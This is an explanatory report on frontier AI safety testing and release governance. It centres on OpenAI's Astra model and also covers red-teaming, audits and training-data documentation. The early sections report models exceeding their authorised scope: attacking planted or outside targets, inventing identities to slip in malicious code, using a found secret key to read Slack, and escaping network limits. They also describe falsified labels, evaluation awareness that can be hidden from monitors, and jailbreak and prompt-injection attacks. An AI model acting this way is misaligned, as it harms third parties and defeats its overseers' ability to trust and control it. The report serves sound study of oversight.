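OpenAI designed one such test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It gave each model extremely hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted an easier target in nearby systems outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of cases. In simulated office work, Astra caused an unintended result, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for Sol. Astra did less well when it met a barrier such as an access-denied error, looking for a way around it in 19% of those runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

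The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test and got a more worrying result. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. These attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Other models simulated everything, so nobody was harmed.

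OpenAI's zero and the institute's 12% can both be correct, because OpenAI's test had only two planted services and the institute's test offered a different temptation. A manager who saw only OpenAI's result would form a much better opinion of Astra than one who saw both.

### Red teaming

Red-teamers need time, skill and good information about the system they are attacking. They list the attacks that succeed, and the company tries to block them and then tests again. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

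OpenAI did much of this work with automated attackers. It estimated that running the target model alone took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip in one part of the testing. The attackers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attack code, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks. They knew which layer of protection had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The criteria matter because some jailbreaks get past the refusals but leave the model too confused to be useful.

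Comparisons between models can mislead here. Astra refused 97% of a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, and Sol refused 6%. OpenAI had generated those prompts with programs instructed to defeat GPT models, and it cautioned that Sol's score didn't represent ordinary use. OpenAI took half of the prompts from a program it had kept out of training, to check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers.

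Real attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems, used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads while working. When attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against Sol. Allowing only one attempt per scenario would have made both models look safer. OpenAI accepts that some widely usable jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

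### Trial use by staff

Astra had to pass a set of conduct tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding assistant, and even then the company restricted access at first. A monitoring system checked the model's work and could alert people to stop it. Trial use exposes a model to real tasks not designed as tests. It also gives testers impressions of the model, which are easy to discount. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o although some testers had felt that something was off.

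OpenAI also ran a larger experiment using 54,218 of its employees' past tasks from Codex, its coding tool. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write that turn while another model imitated the software tools. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for Sol. In one, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for passwords and keys.

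The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model, asked to pick the genuine transcript from a pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI's engineers also use the model differently from the public, so the company treated the results mainly as evidence about internal risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines internal use company by company, on a schedule separate from any release.

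### What a clean result can prove

Several of Astra's results were zeros, and people easily read too much into a zero. Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations and that each test is an independent random draw from those conversations. The probability that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* tests in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

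*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

With a thousand clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. If the public then has ten million conversations with the model, anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures would be consistent with the perfect test result. A developer would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

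The same formula applies to three of the clean results in OpenAI's card. Two concern "dots", always-on assistants that run on Astra and that OpenAI launched at the end of September.

| Test with no observed failures | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Dots receive misleading notifications | 151 | 2.0% |
| An attacker repeatedly refines a malicious email to dots | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Astra labels research data after a warning about the harm from errors | 20,000 | 0.015% |

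OpenAI reported the first result as a misalignment rate of "0.00%", which looks far more precise than 151 tasks can justify.

Apollo's data-labelling test shows how easily a small test can miss a rare fault. Without the warning about harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have found no falsified labels about 18% of the time, and a test of 100 runs about 84%. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to catch it.

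Apollo's result also shows that a test can underestimate the failure rate in real use when the two differ. With the warning, the upper bound is 0.015%, but without it, the observed rate was more than ten times higher in otherwise similar work. The formula applies only to situations like those in the test, and customers won't reliably explain to the model why honesty matters. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate. OpenAI builds many of its tests from unusually hard cases and warns that their failure rates are higher than those in ordinary use.

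The trials must also be independent. In another test of dots, OpenAI ran 100 simulations with 166 malicious emails in each, and none of the 16,600 emails succeeded. Counting each email as a separate trial gives an upper bound of 0.018%. But emails in the same simulation reach the same assistant in the same circumstances, so it is safer to count each simulation as one trial. On that count, up to 3% of such simulations could contain a successful attack. The 2,638 attempts in the table came from 100 chains of related emails, so that bound is probably too low as well.

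Graders miss things, and the formula counts only the failures they notice. If a grader catches half of them, the bound doubles.

Changing a checkpoint after testing also creates a problem, because all the trials sampled the old model. Strictly speaking, even a patch that fixes a known fault resets *n* to zero. In practice, a small change probably leaves most behaviour alone, and developers rerun some old tests to check. OpenAI did this with known jailbreaks for Astra. How much to rerun is a matter of judgement, and the decision is difficult when the fix arrives two days before the launch.

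### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, undermines that assumption. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, its clean trials are not a representative sample of its behavior in ordinary use, and running more of them doesn't fix that.

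In Apollo's tests, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 51%. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI's best reply comes from the simulated Codex tasks. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had written about being in a test, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, but it accounts only for awareness that a model puts into words. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus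 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem. It also points out that the graders come largely from the same model family as the model they judge, so they may share its assumptions. The critique argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Astra's chain of thought is also less reliable as evidence than Sol's. OpenAI tested whether the models could follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was of moderate length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Sol 16%. A model that can control what it writes there could, at least in principle, leave out any mention that it might be in a test.

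Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK institute said that Astra sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in its simulated hacking exercises. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the results are much less alarming. But the institute also said that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions. It was still running experiments to find out which explanation fits Astra.

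METR had anticipated part of this problem when it wrote about Sol. It found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra does show far fewer faults. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's training worked, which is more plausible because the company built several of the tests after training had finished. But the test results alone can't rule out that Astra learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks ruling that out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems.

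### How long the testing lasts

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to GPT-4o. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed that model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave testers only days with its newest models, when it had once given them months. A former employee also criticised the company for testing earlier checkpoints than the ones it released. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the released models.

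Outside testers still had little time with Astra in 2026. Apollo tested it for three days and had fast access to a checkpoint with a visible chain of thought for only two of them. The UK institute said limited time meant it analyzed whether monitors could keep track of Astra in less depth, and it could not complete the part involving longer tasks with tools. OpenAI's own staff had longer, since the company was already tightening its controls on Astra in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack in July.

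OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. Apollo completed 30,000 runs of its data-labelling task despite the short window, and more runs tighten the statistical bound. But automation helps much less with the work that still takes people time, such as reading transcripts, noticing that a browser is missing some of its protections, and designing a new test when the first one gives a strange result.

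### The written report

At the end of the review, staff turn thousands of results into a document. OpenAI wrote two about Astra's safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group and the leaders who approved the launch used an internal report, which included details that could help attackers. The public system card contains a summary, so outsiders who disagree with the decision have less evidence than the people who made it.

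A developer may also publish its argument about risk later than its test results. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 argues that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The company published the report on 10 February 2026, several days after the system card, according to the card's changelog. The public therefore could not check the reasoning before the model's release.

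Reports also contain ordinary mistakes. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. It had made a more important revision on 9 September, six days after the release began, when it expanded its discussion of the limits of the conduct tests and stated that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

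The shorter documents, which a busy executive is more likely to read before a launch meeting, leave out most of these doubts. OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and does not mention evaluation awareness. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The system card also reports zero for its own version of that test, but warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks. The UK institute's more worrying results appear only in the full card.

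## The release decision: who recommends, who decides, who can overrule

Once staff have finished their reports on a model, senior management at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decides whether to release it. All three companies publish rules for this decision, but the amount of detail varies widely. Most of the people who could overrule management sit on boards.

### OpenAI's advisory group, chief executive and board

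Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a model's test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company. For a model at the High or Critical level, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose stronger ones if it finds them inadequate. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

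The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and the group's recommendation doesn't bind him. He can also decide without the group, a rule OpenAI included so that the group could not "filibuster" a launch. A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that somebody has to be accountable for the company's risks, and a committee that could delay its advice indefinitely could in practice veto a launch. But leadership also appoints the group's chair and appoints its members to one-year terms, so a member who keeps advising against launches needs to be reappointed by the people whose launches she opposes.

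The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review any decision, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, and Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, described its authority to delay launches. In October 2025, during its corporate restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. This is a strong formal power, but to use it, part-time directors would have to learn of a problem in time and trust their own reading of the evidence over that of the executives who run the company.

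In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, joined the board and the committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His technical expertise should make it harder for the committee to accept a weak safety argument, although he is only one member.

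OpenAI records the reports the advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The framework has no rule about recording dissent. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation that nearly half the members opposed could reach the chief executive looking much like a unanimous one. Adding a line with the number of objectors and their reasons would take almost no effort.

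OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, staff also document why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. Recording those conditions is especially useful because a later reader can check whether they have come about. For the EU, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks.

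The two frameworks also define a disaster differently. The Preparedness Framework concerns harms such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. A risk could therefore be too small for the Preparedness Framework but well within the scope of the governance framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer governance framework as a way to apply relevant parts of it in public.

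### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

In 2025 OpenAI had not agreed on a standard for the safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them, and it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it announced a pause in internal work on Astra, which might already have reached the Critical level for hacking, until the work met stricter security controls. The company was still rewriting the framework eleven days later, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

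*Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing early on a suspicion when it could have waited for proof. But it apparently had to decide what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release. A standard written a year earlier would have been easier for outsiders to trust.

The clearest change was to when safety staff can stop work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI kept Astra projects paused until it had moved them to systems that met the new security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, the company's vice-president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements,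 however long that took. A researcher whose run can't start has a strong reason to fix the problem, and the company doesn't yet have a launch date to meet.

A second pause came after a model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings on 20 September and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account of the incident. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also accepted that requiring safety cases would slow its releases.

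The formal chain, however, looks much the same. In November OpenAI still described a role for the advisory group and oversight by the board's committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers the company dismissed that autumn, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to both bodies and to a Mission Advisory Council because they considered these bodies responsible for safety oversight.

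The status of the team that supplies the evidence is also disputed. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Both sides could be describing the same reorganisation, since a company can move most of a team's members and keep the team's name. For the release decision, the important question is whether the people who write the Capabilities Report still have a manager who will defend an unwelcome finding.

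### Anthropic's two decision-makers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety framework, decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined version 2.2 of that framework, from May 2025, which detailed the steps. Staff wrote a capability report and a safeguards report. The two executives decided after considering both reports and feedback from inside and sometimes outside the company.

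The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions, so he had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether his role was to make decisions or to challenge the people who did. This matters because an officer who helps decide on a launch has a stake in defending it afterwards, and the company then needs someone else to question it.

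Anthropic's board approved the policy and received both reports. So did the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who can choose a majority of its directors. The trust had no veto over individual launches. Its power works slowly, through directors who could replace the chief executive, so it is poorly suited to stopping an imminent launch.

Version 2.2 handled dissent better than OpenAI's framework. It required Anthropic to send the board and the trust the deployment decision, the safeguards report and any feedback, including internal feedback, before deployment. An evaluator's objection could therefore reach people who did not report to the chief executive, although the company decided whom to ask for feedback.

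Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3, which relies more on regular risk reports. The new version removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained the change, unlike some competitors that had weakened their frameworks. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one careful developer may just let a less careful one get ahead. But under the old policy, an evaluator who wanted a pause had to show that the safeguards fell short. She may now also have to persuade the executives about the state of the competition, which she probably knows less about than they do.

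### Google DeepMind's safety councils

Google DeepMind publishes much less. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, it required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve a plan when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability. It gave three examples: its AGI Safety Council, which considers risks from very advanced AI; its Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects more broadly; and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It did not specify which council would handle a given model or what would happen if the councils disagreed.

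DeepMind updated the framework while Stelling and colleagues were assessing it. They found only a general reference to governance bodies, with no indication of whether these bodies advise or oversee. The framework does not specify who drafts the recommendation, whether it binds management, or whether anyone records dissent. Google's company-wide rules give launch decisions to "executive reviewers", so the councils may only advise people elsewhere in Google. DeepMind may well have a careful internal process, but an employee who wanted to show that the company had skipped a step would have trouble finding a public description of that step.

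### How twelve published frameworks compare

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each criterion at 0% (no mention), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% (an exemplary commitment), and recorded a reason and a supporting quotation for each of the 780 scores. One researcher initially scored most criteria and a second scored those on governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

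The criteria carry different weights but fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these groups, which average to 34%, the highest overall score of the twelve. OpenAI scored 33% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are very low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and the industries they compared AI with have had decades to develop their practices. It may be fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already promise. A developer that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting commitments that others have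 already made.

The governance scores for the three companies show where each chain is weak:

| What the framework commits the company to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| An executive responsible for AI risk | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| Risk oversight by a board committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
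| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |

OpenAI, whose committee can reverse a launch, and Naver, a South Korean company whose board or risk committee makes the final decision, shared the top score of 90% on board oversight. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. On internal audit, which covers whether a unit can independently tell the committee if staff followed the rules, Microsoft scored highest at 50%, and seven companies, including OpenAI, scored 0%.

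The scores measure written promises, so they miss any good practices a company hasn't published and don't show whether it keeps its promises. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share its evaluation results. They also didn't judge whether the promised processes were good ones. They disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20% because it also counted research and other activities.

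The wording of the promises also limits them. Developers often write that they "may consider" an action, which leaves the decision open. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the companies to lower their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public announcement and safeguards that remained stronger than the competitor's. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation, and a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

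### Internal audit and its limits

An internal auditor checks how the company handled its releases and reports directly to the board, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe. She might take the last ten releases and check whether the advisory group received its report before each launch, whether the evaluators tested the version customers got, and whether anyone wrote down why the company accepted the remaining risk. If two of the ten had no report, she would tell the directors without needing the chief executive's permission.

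Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels: the model itself, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and the way people make decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Auditing decision-making is cheaper and causes little delay, because committees and their powers change slowly.

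A company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have an internal chief auditor bring in specialists. Outsiders are usually more independent, but giving them access to unreleased models and security records creates another way for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest limits on what each auditor can see, or a secure room for the most sensitive material. The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to put someone in charge of assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't require an internal audit department. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 also covers internal controls and an outside auditor.

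The main objection is that an audit can confirm that everyone followed a bad process. For instance, the two Bard reviewers disagreed with their director about how much risk was acceptable. An auditor couldn't have settled that, but could have checked whether the executives received the text the reviewers wrote. Anthropic's external reviews under version 2.2 had a similar limit, since they covered compliance with procedure but not whether the results were good. A clean audit report may even reassure directors who should be asking about the model.

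Auditors also take up safety staff's time before a launch, which is a real drawback. But the quickest audit only compares the list of launches with the list of approvals, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 shows why that check is hard to argue against.

### The joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft bypassed

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new models before either company released them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said he had been told that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. The newspaper reported that Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in the tests, but later confirmed that it had used GPT-4 without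 the board's approval.

According to *The Optimist* (2025), a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned about the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that winter that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

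The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether the board had to review the model at all. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said no review was required. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so. In recorded testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said that what Altman had told her was not true.

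The evidence on this point comes mostly from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included screenshots of her messages in a memo to the directors before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023. He testified that he got the screenshots from her, so his memo doesn't independently confirm her account. Altman may have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer, and whether a cheaper version of an existing model needed a full review was a fair question. A law firm that later investigated the removal for OpenAI concluded that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, but that doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

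In both episodes, the rules required approval, but nothing stopped people from going ahead without it. Microsoft had the model and could switch it on for users in India. The directors could have objected, but they didn't know about the test. Toner and Murati each found a discrepancy only because they asked for a document or checked a statement with the person it came from, and a safety process shouldn't depend on luck. An auditor who compared Microsoft's tests with the board's approvals would have noticed the missing approval, though probably after the test had started. A technical lock that kept the model unavailable until someone entered an approval would have worked sooner.

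OpenAI's current framework partly fixes the GPT-4 Turbo problem. It covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, so an executive can no longer settle them by citing the lawyers. But someone still has to bring those cases to the group, and the people most likely to notice that an update is unusually capable may be the ones who want to release it.

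### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

The Bard reviewers had no written requirement to cite, but this finding matched one. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to consider harm that a highly capable model might cause on its own, as well as harm by malicious users. OpenAI can argue, among other things, that such a model is safe because it consistently follows instructions that rule out dangerous actions. An evaluator with transcripts of the model exceeding its authority can show that this argument fails.

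Circumstances also made stopping much easier for OpenAI. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a model had got past its network restrictions eight days before the newspaper report. Another model that went beyond its instructions would have been very hard to explain to customers or governments. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market less than a month, so OpenAI still had a current product to sell during a delay. Google had no such product when it approved Bard.

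It isn't publicly clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay or the board's committee pressed for it. Under the framework, leadership could have ordered the delay on its own. The case is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release when the executives accept what the tests mean, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the chief executive wanted to launch and his advisers objected. The directors would then need to hear about the objection before launch, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell them.

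## Training-data documentation and analysis tools shared with researchers

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests that nobody outside the company can repeat. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about a model only with what the developer has released, and how much they can verify depends on the claim.

If a company reports that its model scored 90% on a chemistry exam, a researcher who wants to repeat the test needs the same checkpoint, the exact prompts and settings, and the grading program. To find out whether the model is good at chemistry or has memorised the exam, she also needs to search its training data for the questions. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test material that appears in training data. OpenAI suspected a similar problem when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set of known software flaws, so it built a second set from flaws that became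 public after the training data ended. An outsider repeating that check would have to trust the date OpenAI gives for the end of the data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies had released about their main models. Twelve published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. Five released their model's weights. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the tests.

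### Datasheets, model cards and data cards

Researchers have proposed several standard documents to fill these gaps. Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended uses. The people who made a dataset answer a long list of questions, including why they created it, who paid for it, what it contains, what is missing, and whether the people whose words or pictures are in it knew and consented. They also explain how they cleaned the data, which uses to avoid, and who will correct errors later.

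A model card describes the trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- to two-page document stating who built the model, what it is for, and how well it performs for different groups of people. For example, a face-analysis program that is right 95% of the time overall could still fail often on older women, and a good model card would show this. The template has a heading for training data, but Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies might not be able to share much under it. System cards, such as the one for Astra, developed from model cards and are much longer.

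Mahima Pushkarna and two colleagues at Google proposed data cards in 2022, partly because datasheet readers differ so much in expertise. A data card arranges its answers in layers. A reader might first learn whether a dataset contains personal information, then which kinds and how the team handled them, and finally why the team kept them.

Developers write these documents about their own work, so a reader without the data can't verify the answers. Developers also publish the documents late or leave things out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Google was slow to release the model card for Gemini 2.5, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues found that model cards and technical reports generally lacked essential information, such as the model's size.

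### What Google disclosed about LaMDA's data

*LaMDA* (January 2022), Google's paper on its conversational model of the same name, describes a pre-training dataset of 1.56 trillion words from 2.97 billion documents and 1.12 billion dialogues. Half of the dataset was dialogue from public forums. C4 (a public collection of web pages), English Wikipedia and programming sites made up an eighth each. The remaining eighth came from other web pages, half of them in languages other than English.

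Even these percentages are hard to interpret. Wikipedia's eighth of the 1.56 trillion words would be 195 billion, but English Wikipedia had only about 4 billion words at the time. Google may have counted the same articles roughly fifty times, or the percentages may describe how often training drew on each source. The paper also gives a batch size of 256,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and about 3 million training steps for the largest model. That makes 0.77 trillion tokens, while the dataset has 2.81 trillion. If those figures are right, Google trained that model on less than half of the dataset, and finding a passage in the data wouldn't prove that the model had learned from it.

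One of the paper's sample conversations shows why contamination matters. A user told LaMDA a story in which Anthony leaves a book on a table and Sonya moves it to a drawer while he is away. When asked where Anthony would look first, LaMDA wrongly answered the drawer. The user corrected it and then told a similar story about Sally, Anne and a marble, and this time LaMDA answered correctly.

The second story is the Sally and Anne test, a famous psychology test of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. LaMDA may have applied the user's correction to this story. But descriptions of the test, with the right answer, are common online, including on Wikipedia, so LaMDA may instead have reproduced an answer from its training data. A researcher could start to separate these explanations by searching the data for both stories and then testing the model on new ones. From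 Google's list of source types, she can only conclude that contamination is likely.

Researchers also need the training data to answer some questions about bias. Google acknowledged that a model like LaMDA might rarely refer to women as chief executives. A researcher with the data could count how often it describes women and men in that job and check whether the model copies the imbalance or makes it worse. Without the data, she can measure only the model's answers. The breakdown of the training data doesn't list the forums that supplied half of it, so she can't estimate who wrote that half.

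Google sometimes used the data to explain odd outputs. When LaMDA was asked to play Mount Everest, it occasionally referred to the mountain in the third person. The LaMDA paper suggests this happened because most of the training data consists of people talking as people. That explanation sounds right, and it might also apply to the statements about feelings that led the engineer Blake Lemoine to believe LaMDA was sentient. But outsiders couldn't trace any of these sentences to the forum posts they may have come from.

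Google gave more detail about the conversations it collected from paid crowdworkers to improve the model. It reported collecting 8,000 dialogues with 48,000 turns for safety training, and disclosed that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the workers. All the annotated data amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. A small dataset that a company commissioned is much easier to document than a trillion words from the internet, but most of the model's knowledge came from the undocumented data.

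### OPT-175B and OLMo

In May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. It gave researchers the weights on request and published the training code, a datasheet, a model card and a logbook of more than 100 pages. Engineers kept the logbook while they trained the model on 992 chips over about two months. They restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, often after hardware failures, and lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, when training became unstable. Papers usually leave out such improvised decisions, although anyone trying to reproduce the model needs to know about them.

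The datasheet was more useful for explaining the model's behaviour. Meta found that OPT-175B produced toxic text more readily than comparable models, and suspected that the unmoderated social media conversations in its training data were the cause. Outsiders could investigate this explanation because Meta had named Reddit as a source and several other components were already public. But they could not search the exact training data, because Meta did not release the assembled dataset.

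The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, releases its training data along with its models. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens and a small model, OLMo-1B, that Ai2 trained on it to test the data. OLMo-1B did slightly better on average than TinyLlama, a model of similar size trained on roughly as many tokens. StableLM 2, another small model, scored higher on most of the tests, but its developer had not shared the composition of its data. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the higher scores came from better data, more repetition of the data, or test questions included in it. In November 2025, Ai2 published the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 3.

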